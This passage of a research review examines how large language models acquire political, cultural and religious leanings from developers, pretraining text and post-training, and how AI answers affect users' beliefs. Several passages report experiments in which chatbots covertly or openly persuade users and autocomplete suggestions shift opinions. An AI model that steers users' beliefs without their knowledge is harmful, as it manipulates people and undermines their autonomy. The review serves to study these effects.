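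A better test would use surveys that record each person's religion. Researchers could ask a model to play many Moroccan Muslims and see whether only about 15% of them favour equal inheritance, as in the Pew survey, and whether most of the rest still think a woman should decide about the veil. This would still test only opinions, not the reasons for them. A Moroccan woman who supports equal inheritance because of how she reads the Qur'an gives the same survey answer as a neighbour who supports it because he no longer believes in God.

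## Comparisons that trace a leaning to its source

People who accuse models of importing values usually blame either the developers or the training text. To tell which is responsible, researchers need comparisons that change one thing and hold the rest constant. They can ask models from several companies the same question in the same language, so that any differences come from something the companies did. They can also ask one model the question in several languages, so that only the language changes. Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, which lets researchers see what that stage added.

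None of these comparisons fully isolates the source of a leaning. Developers choose the pretraining text as well as the raters, so a leaning that comes from the text may still result from a developer's choices. Translating a question into Arabic may also change its meaning slightly.

### Describing four thousand people

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison across developers and languages. It asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures rather than answer questionnaires. Each model did this in whichever of the six official UN languages it supports. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively its description portrayed the person. The researchers had labelled each person with political tags, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the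 ratings for each tag.

Western models described people associated with equality, peace, minorities and human rights more favorably than other models, and models from Arab countries described them less favorably. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models gave more favorable descriptions of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly gave more favorable descriptions of Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

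The prompt's language made a similar difference. Models prompted in English, French and Spanish gave similar patterns of ratings, while those prompted in Arabic, Chinese or Russian differed. But the set of models also varied by language. For example, two of the nine models that answered in Arabic came from Arab countries, and YandexGPT, a Russian model, supports only Russian and English. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that region and language are closely linked, and did not try to identify causes.

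The comparison of American models with one another is better evidence of developers' influence, because it holds country and language constant. In English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. These companies can all draw on much the same English-language web, so the differences probably come from how they filtered it or from post-training. Chinese models prompted in Chinese also differed, with Alibaba's Qwen more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

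Silma, from Saudi Arabia, is a version of Google's Gemma that its developer trained further for Arabic. It came out near the conservative and nationalist extreme, while Google's Gemini was near the other end. This comparison is only suggestive because Gemma and Gemini are different models, but it fits the view that a developer can shift a model's leanings considerably after someone else has pretrained it.

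The data date from late 2024, and the scores are relative. A warm score for Gemini means it was warmer than the other models but doesn't show how it compares with any human population. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, as saying that the effects may be small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models.

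### Chinese models that answer like Americans

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that Chinese models answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, which suggests that a model's values don't simply follow its developer's country. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models 36 questions about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce can be justified. Then they compared each model's pattern of answers with those of individual Chinese and American respondents, using a measure that works like an ordinary correlation, with 1 for an identical pattern and 0 for no relationship.

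All 20 models were closer to the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap was about 0.30, and it was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Prompting in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese narrowed the gap only slightly.

A few subjects account for much of the leaning. Like the American respondents, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The models also gave very high ratings to statements about not hurting others, which Chinese respondents rated about average. But the questions on moral concerns are a weak test of nationality, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents. Five models refused to answer some of the survey questions, on subjects such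 as abortion, and were left out of that part of the main comparison.

Both findings can be true because Buyl's method compares models with one another, while Haslett's compares them with people. Suppose Americans rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 6 out of 10 on average and Chinese people rate it at 3, while American models give it 8 and Chinese models give it 7. The Chinese models are then more conservative than the American ones, but both groups of models are closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The two studies also cover different subjects. A Chinese company has strong political reasons to care how its model describes a Hong Kong dissident, and much weaker ones to care how it rates casual sex.

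Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about why the Chinese models resemble Americans. About half the text on the web is in English. Chinese developers may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Training a model to be "harmless" may also favour the American emphasis on care. Any of these could help explain how a small DeepSeek model tied for first place on the Gospel Coalition's test of Christian answers. A believer who switches to a Chinese chatbot out of distrust for Silicon Valley may therefore still encounter Silicon Valley's values.

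### Before and after post-training

The most direct way to separate the text from the raters is to test the same model before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven small models, three of them Western and four Chinese. The models read short accounts of clashes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a mere habit of choosing option A would not look like loyalty. They measured a model's preference for China as

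preference = ln P(China) − ln P(other country)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Zero means no preference.

Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen scored −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Afterwards it scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was 01.AI's Yi.

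The paper's title is too strong for these results. Seven coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as six to one about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. When the researchers let the models explain their reasoning before choosing, Qwen picked China and its opponent almost equally often. The pretrained models' scores are also hard to interpret. A neutral score may mean that the model has no preference, or that it has one that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Mistral's pretrained model, for instance, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of less than 0.1%.

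Bladon and Bent also claim that Mistral, a French model, favours France only when prompted in French. They claim that no other model favours France after post-training, but their own figures show five others doing so when prompted in French, and Google's Gemma does so more strongly than Mistral. Prompting in Chinese moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China, but on average the shift was not reliably larger than in their pretrained versions. The effect of language may therefore come largely from pretraining, even if post-training determines which country a model prefers in English.

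The study also cannot show whether anyone at Alibaba wanted a pro-China model. Bladon and Bent noted that training for helpfulness or harmlessness could shift a model's view of countries as a side effect. A chatbot's preference for reformist readings of scripture could likewise be intended or a side effect of training.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Post-training can also carry values forward from pretraining. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In the idealised mathematics of this method, the probability of an answer y after training is

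new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × reward for y)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. So for two readings of a verse, A and B,

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β × (reward for A − reward for B))

If pretraining made a reformist reading three times as likely as a traditional one, and the reward model scores the two equally, the reformist reading stays three times as likely. So raters with no theological preference would leave the existing leaning in place.

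Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word in its vocabulary. Earlier work had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

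More generally, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models these were built on. They also trained their own reward models, varying the source and amount of preference data, and report that the difference was surprisingly durable.

One-word answers are very different from an interpretation of the Qur'an, and the models didn't divide simply into liberal and conservative. Llama-based models favoured words about fairness and authority, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Still, Meta and Google, which make Llama and Gemma, are both American companies, so "Western training text" is too broad an explanation. Two companies in the same country can produce pretrained models with different values, and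 those values can carry over into the reward models that are supposed to represent human raters.

### Sample answers that nobody chose for their values

Post-training usually uses sample answers first, then ratings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models through both steps, asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing.

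The choice of sample answers affected the models' political stances. The researchers trained the same models on either WildChat, a popular collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a popular collection of artificial examples of tasks. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of one small Llama model's stance by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca instead raised the supportive share by 15 points. People mainly use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could change a model's politics without intending to. WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies. If so, training on WildChat passed OpenAI's habits to models that OpenAI did not develop.

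Training on ratings then changed the models' stances much less, according to Bhatia and colleagues, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard collections differ mostly in style. This is true for abortion, but on climate change one method raised support by 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. When the researchers trained the models on pairs of answers written to take opposite stances, one widely used method amplified the preferred stance, while another barely changed the models' stances.

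If this carries over to religion, a developer who wants to know why a chatbot sounds reformist should look at the sample answers first. A few hundred sample answers about marriage, written by people thinking about politeness and safety, might affect its leaning more than all the ratings that followed.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training text itself, which is possible only for the few models whose developers publish it. They sampled documents used to train three open models and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral. In the pretraining text, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In the sample answers used to post-train OLMo 3, the only model whose post-training data they could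 examine, the ratio was 6.3 to 1.

They then compared the text's stances on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, with the models' stances. The correlation was 0.88, and most of the pretrained models already showed it. Eight issues are too few to prove much, and a correlation can't show that different text would have produced a different model. Bhatia's experiments do show this for sample answers, because the researchers changed the set of answers and kept the pretrained model the same.

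Bladon and Bent found little preference between countries before post-training, but Ceron and colleagues found political stances at that stage. The results are compatible. Web text contains thousands of arguments for protecting the environment, but it may not consistently favour China or France in an imaginary dispute over airspace. Different values can enter a model at different stages, so a finding about patriotism may be weak evidence of where a leaning on marriage law comes from.

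### Summaries that changed their source

The closest test of whether a chatbot will tell a believer what an encyclical or a fatwa says used a model that no longer exists. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2021 on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had very little post-training. More than 93% of its training text was in English. The researchers gave it laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries and asked for summaries.

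Some of the summaries reversed or replaced the values in the originals. An Australian firearms policy became a threat to liberty, a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir became dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal became a case for controlling immigration.

These changes may be American, but they are hardly progressive. A model that makes similar changes might make a papal letter on migrants sound more nationalist than the pope intended. Early GPT-3 also produced crudely prejudiced text about religion. Johnson and colleagues cite another study from 2021, in which the model associated Muslims with violence in 66% of its completions, compared with 15% for Christians.

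The study was exploratory, and the researchers chose texts with strong local values. With so little post-training, the model may also simply have failed to summarise some of them. Current models summarise far better. The results are therefore best read as showing what pretraining on mostly English text could do before developers had learned to correct it.

Documents from the United Nations and UNESCO kept their values better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language written to win wide agreement resists this kind of change. Alternatively, the model may have seen such phrases many times because they appear all over the web. If familiarity protects a text, a famous document such as *Dignitatis Humanae* should survive a summary better than a ruling by a provincial mufti, but users are much less likely to notice when a summary has changed the ruling. Researchers could test this on current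 models by having members of a tradition check whether summaries of both kinds of document soften an obligation or add a reason.

### What developers write down

Developers' published rules are evidence of their intentions, which comparisons between models can't show. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be a presence that people across religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. When Claude argues for a position it doesn't hold, it should use terms that the position's supporters would recognise. Explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't count as endorsing it, provided the context makes that clear. This is close to Rawls's rule for honest conjecture, but a user who asks "What does Islam say?" may not realise that the context matters.

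The constitution also describes the strands of human ethical tradition as still growing and finding ways to "do better by their own lights", which is very nearly a definition of internal critique. A restorationist could accept the phrase "by their own lights" and still object to the word "growing". Where traditions disagree, the constitution gives special weight to the strands that stress cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. This resembles the political liberalism that March described, but it still favours some voices within a tradition over those that regard compromise as the problem.

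OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, relies more on neutrality. Its 2025 versions tell a model to have no agenda of its own and to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. On moral questions, the model should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but say plainly that clear violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Under these rules, a model could tell a user that hitting a wife is wrong and still report that classical jurists permitted it. The rules are less helpful in deciding whether Musawah's view of marriage is "significant", or whose sources on Islamic law are reliable.

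Neither document tells a model to favour reformers, but a rule can have unintended effects or fail to have the intended ones. Since 2023, China's internet regulator has required Chinese models to reflect socialist values, but Haslett and colleagues still found those models closer to Americans.

### A filter for Arab norms

Developers in the Gulf have tried to correct for Western values directly. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) describe a filter they built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The filter gives each of a chatbot's Arabic or English answers a score for harmlessness and another for fit with Arab culture. An operator can block answers that score below a chosen level.

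The researchers began with answers that users of Fanar, the institute's chatbot, had flagged as contrary to Arab norms. They sorted these by subject, including family, gender roles and religion, and added more subjects. Language models then wrote questions on these subjects and answered them, sometimes instructed to follow Arab and Middle Eastern norms and sometimes Western ones. Other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the filter learned to predict the scores. On a separate set of more than 1,000 questions, the filter's scores differed from those of human raters by 0.79 points on average, about as much as the raters differed from one another.

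The developers defined cultural fit as agreement with norms "widely" recognised in Arab societies, and chose not to model differences between Arab communities. A filter built this way favours the majority view, or what its makers take that view to be. The training examples make this worse for reformers, because they contrast Arab norms with Western ones and leave no obvious place for an Arab who disagrees with other Arabs. Tunisia, an Arab country, has banned polygamy since 1956, yet an answer defending the ban might well lose points for being Western.

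The scoring method also favours caution, because one judge's low score is enough to mark an answer down on culture. The researchers averaged the judges' scores for harmlessness but took the lowest score for culture. If three judges give an answer 5, 5 and 2 on both measures, it gets a 4 for harmlessness but a 2 for culture. The judges were models from Alibaba, Google and the Canadian company Cohere, so a filter meant to protect Arab norms learned them partly from foreign models' judgments about what Arabs believe.

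Fatehkia and colleagues illustrate the need for the filter with the question of whether it is acceptable to eat frog meat. A chatbot might reply that frog is safe and that some people consider it a delicacy. The researchers say this reply conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. Three of the four Sunni schools forbid frog, but the Maliki school, the main one in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, generally permits it. The filter could therefore block an answer that is consistent with a Moroccan user's own school of law.

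## Studies of what AI answers do to users and communities

A filter that blocks a Maliki ruling matters only if people rely on the answers that get through. The worries about importing values and freezing traditions are also predictions about how AI answers affect people. Researchers have tested such predictions in experiments, but seldom on religious questions. Most of the evidence about believers comes from surveys and interviews.

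### Diwali without the goddess

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The others wrote without suggestions.

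The researchers scored the similarity of pairs of essays on the same topic, with a maximum score of 1. Pairs with one Indian and one American writer averaged 0.48 when both wrote without AI suggestions and 0.54 when both had them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. To see whose writing had changed, the researchers compared assisted essays from one country with unassisted essays from the other. Suggestions brought Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted writing, and Americans' essays 0.12 closer to Indians'.

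A simple program was also less accurate at guessing a writer's country when the writer had AI suggestions (83.5%, down from 90.6%). For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". Because the emails were about leave rather than food or film stars, the suggestions must have changed style as well as subject matter.

Religion was one of the things lost when Indians wrote with AI suggestions, though nobody had argued for a secular Diwali. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps, fireworks and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", but not worship. But the suggestions barely changed which festival people chose. Although GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first, 5 of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about it, compared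 with 3 of the 24 without.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the score of 0.48 averages 2,784 pairs of essays written by only 53 people, and the researchers' tests treat every pair as separate evidence. They also report no test of whether 0.22 is reliably larger than 0.12. Suggestions made Americans' essays more like one another too, so some of the movement may be towards GPT-4o's own style rather than towards American writing. The experiment measured what people wrote in one sitting, not what they believed afterwards.

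### From writing to believing

Other experiments have measured beliefs. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. In one, people wrote about standardised testing while GPT-3.5 offered suggestions in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

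In the other experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. This casts some doubt on the attribution check, which relies on people becoming more cautious once they know whose view they are reading. However, a warning that a tool is biased is not quite the same as a label such as "this is Musawah's view". The researchers measured only short-term effects.

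In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 124 participants for two weeks after they discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from fixed rules or from consequences. Each group moved towards its model's way of reasoning. Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their attachment to consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the gap on rules had shrunk by about two-fifths. Participants also judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered a verdict instead of adopting a principle.

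If the effect is real, a chatbot could change believers' reasons without changing their conclusions. If it always defended fasting by citing the health benefits, people might keep fasting but be less inclined to think of it as a command, much as in Mahmood's example of the veil.

These experiments all made sure that people saw the slanted material. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested more ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 American voters who had already used the study's chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried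 to change their minds. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. This rarity explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still just 0.068, and a passing mention is weaker than a whole conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, so some of them noticed the slant.

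In a side test that may be a better guide to religious questions, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. A woman who asks whether she must obey her husband also raises the subject herself and gets an answer entirely about it. But she may have held her view since childhood, and the answer may not be meant to change it, so the effect on her could be much smaller.

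### When people and models learn from each other

The freezing argument also depends on people repeating a model's answers and later models learning from what those people write. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) gives some evidence that people pass on a model's words. Researchers asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on political propositions, had a model turn those opinions into paragraphs, and invited the participants to edit the paragraphs until they were accurate. Participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways.

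Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out what such a loop could do. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person collects some noisy evidence and combines it with the AI's latest estimate:

person's new estimate = (p × own evidence + λ₂ × q × AI's estimate) ÷ (p + λ₂ × q)

Here p measures how much evidence the person has, q is how confident the AI is, and λ₂ is how much the person trusts the AI. The denominator becomes the person's new confidence. The AI then combines everyone's estimates in the same way, with λ₁ as its trust in each person, and the next round begins.

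The trouble is that the AI's estimate already contains the person's earlier opinion. She takes it for independent support and counts her own view twice. With N − 1 people, each full trip around the loop multiplies the confidence already in circulation by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

New evidence adds only a fixed amount per round, so if the product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and outweighs it. The whole group then becomes certain of a wrong answer that depends on early chance errors. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. For example, if 100 people and an AI give one another's opinions a fifth of their stated weight, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If they give those opinions a twentieth of their stated weight, the product is 0.25, and the group eventually finds the truth.

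A chatbot with millions of users may not exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust usually falls as groups grow, because an AI can't give each of a million people the weight it would give each of ten. The users in their model also never talk to one another, as real believers do. The model doesn't quite describe a frozen tradition either, because it assumes a correct answer and a steady supply of new evidence, which disputes over verse 4:34 lack, and because the opinion that wins need not be the one most people started with.

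Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in natural language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from Reddit, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that summarised all the opinions and gave the summary back to them. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, the simulated people began divided over the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and after 200 rounds they nearly all agreed. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and copies of one model may agree more readily than a congregation would.

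### A year of real conversations

The same researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between some 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used the concepts most connected with morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity as

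diversity = 1 − log(average of T ÷ B) ÷ log T

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number on the smallest branch that holds both of two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of 1,000, diversity would be 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Over the year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The site switched to a newer version of one of the models on three dates, and each time the trend in diversity turned downwards. Qiu and colleagues reason that newer versions have learned from newer human text, so a downturn at the switch suggests that the loop is operating. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

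This finding doesn't establish cause and effect. The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly on those dates, but a new version may attract different users or be useful for different tasks. A new model's habits could also affect what people write even if it had learned nothing from earlier users, in which case there would be no feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and they call the evidence preliminary.

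The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them. A Catholic who defends contraception and one who condemns it both contribute the concept "contraception". Measured diversity could therefore fall even if believers disagreed as much as before, or stay the same even if a minority opinion disappeared.

### What believers do with chatbots

Many people are exposed to whatever effects AI answers about religion have. ChatGPT receives about 70 million questions about religion a week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity, according to OpenAI figures in Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some people may be asking about faiths other than their own.

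The American research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 adults in November 2025, in partnership with Gloo, which has a commercial interest in the findings. About a third of practising Christians had asked AI about the Bible or for spiritual guidance in the past month. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 34% considered AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's, although 83% worried that AI would misinterpret scripture.

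People who say they distrust AI may still be influenced by it. *God says we are right!* (2026) summarises a study in which Muslims said they distrusted AI on religion and preferred scholars' answers, yet chose the AI's answers when they didn't know who had written them. The AI's answers had serious deficiencies that the participants often failed to recognise. This study comes closest to the situation feared by critics who worry that AI imports liberal or Western values, though it measured which answers people liked, not whether their beliefs changed.

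Religious people may also be more exposed than others. *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (DeSteno, 2026) reports studies in which the more religious participants saw chatbots as having more moral authority and asked them for moral guidance more often. This correlation doesn't show that chatbots alter anyone's faith. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that exposure to robot preachers weakens religious commitment, but listening to a robot preach is very different from chatting privately with a chatbot.

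Some believers want AI to give only the most widely accepted interpretation of a disputed Bible passage, which is the kind of answer that critics of deference fear. Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* asked how AI should treat passages on which Christians disagree. Sixty per cent of Protestant pastors wanted it to explain all the major interpretations without choosing one, compared with 26% of practising Christians. Practising Christians were about four times as likely as pastors to want only the most widely accepted interpretation. A company that gave its users what they asked for would therefore hide dissent from some of them.

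Anecdotes from interviews and online posts point the other way. A 31-year-old man in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) described using AI "like a loophole" to ask religious questions without social judgement. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who used a chatbot as a logical authority to criticise doctrine. One felt that the chatbot was confirming conclusions they had already reached, and worried about how easily it could do so. These accounts show that some people use chatbots to question their religion, but not how often they do so or whether it has any effect.

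Clergy report changes in practice more than in belief. According to Barna, about 41% of pastors use AI to prepare Bible studies, and Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* cites a survey in which 65% worried that it could displace their spiritual guidance. Ahmad notes that the United Arab Emirates now delivers official rulings by WhatsApp and text message, in addition to its fatwa chatbot. These sources don't show whether pastors or muftis teach anything different as a result.

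### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to have followed a religious community over time to see whether chatbots change what its members believe. K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026) reports that the American Bible Society's annual survey found Americans more favourable to AI in 2026 than in 2024, but this finding does not show whether their views of what their religion requires had changed.

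A proper test would randomly assign whole congregations, because members talk to one another. Some congregations would get a chatbot that gave only the mainstream view, others would get one that also reported dissenters and their standing, and the rest would get no new chatbot. Researchers would interview members beforehand and then every year for several years. To test whether the chatbots import liberal or Western values, they would record members' reasons as well as their conclusions. To test whether the chatbots freeze the tradition, they would ask members to name a respected opinion they reject, and check whether sermons and study groups still discussed it.

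The study would have to be large. Members of one congregation tend to think alike, so each additional member provides less new information. If researchers interview m people per congregation, and a share ρ of the variation in opinion lies between congregations, they need

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many people as they would if they assigned individuals. With 50 people per congregation and a ρ of 0.05, that is 3.45 times as many. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, about what remained three weeks after the social media conversations, would then take roughly 110 congregations for each version of the chatbot. A shift as small as the one from covert persuasion would take more than 900.

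Keeping congregations to their assigned chatbot would be harder still, since members could open ChatGPT at any time. An easier study would compare communities before and after their authorities introduce an official chatbot, using sermons and rulings from earlier years as a baseline. But authorities who introduce one may already be changing in other ways, so the comparison would be weaker evidence of the chatbot's own effect.
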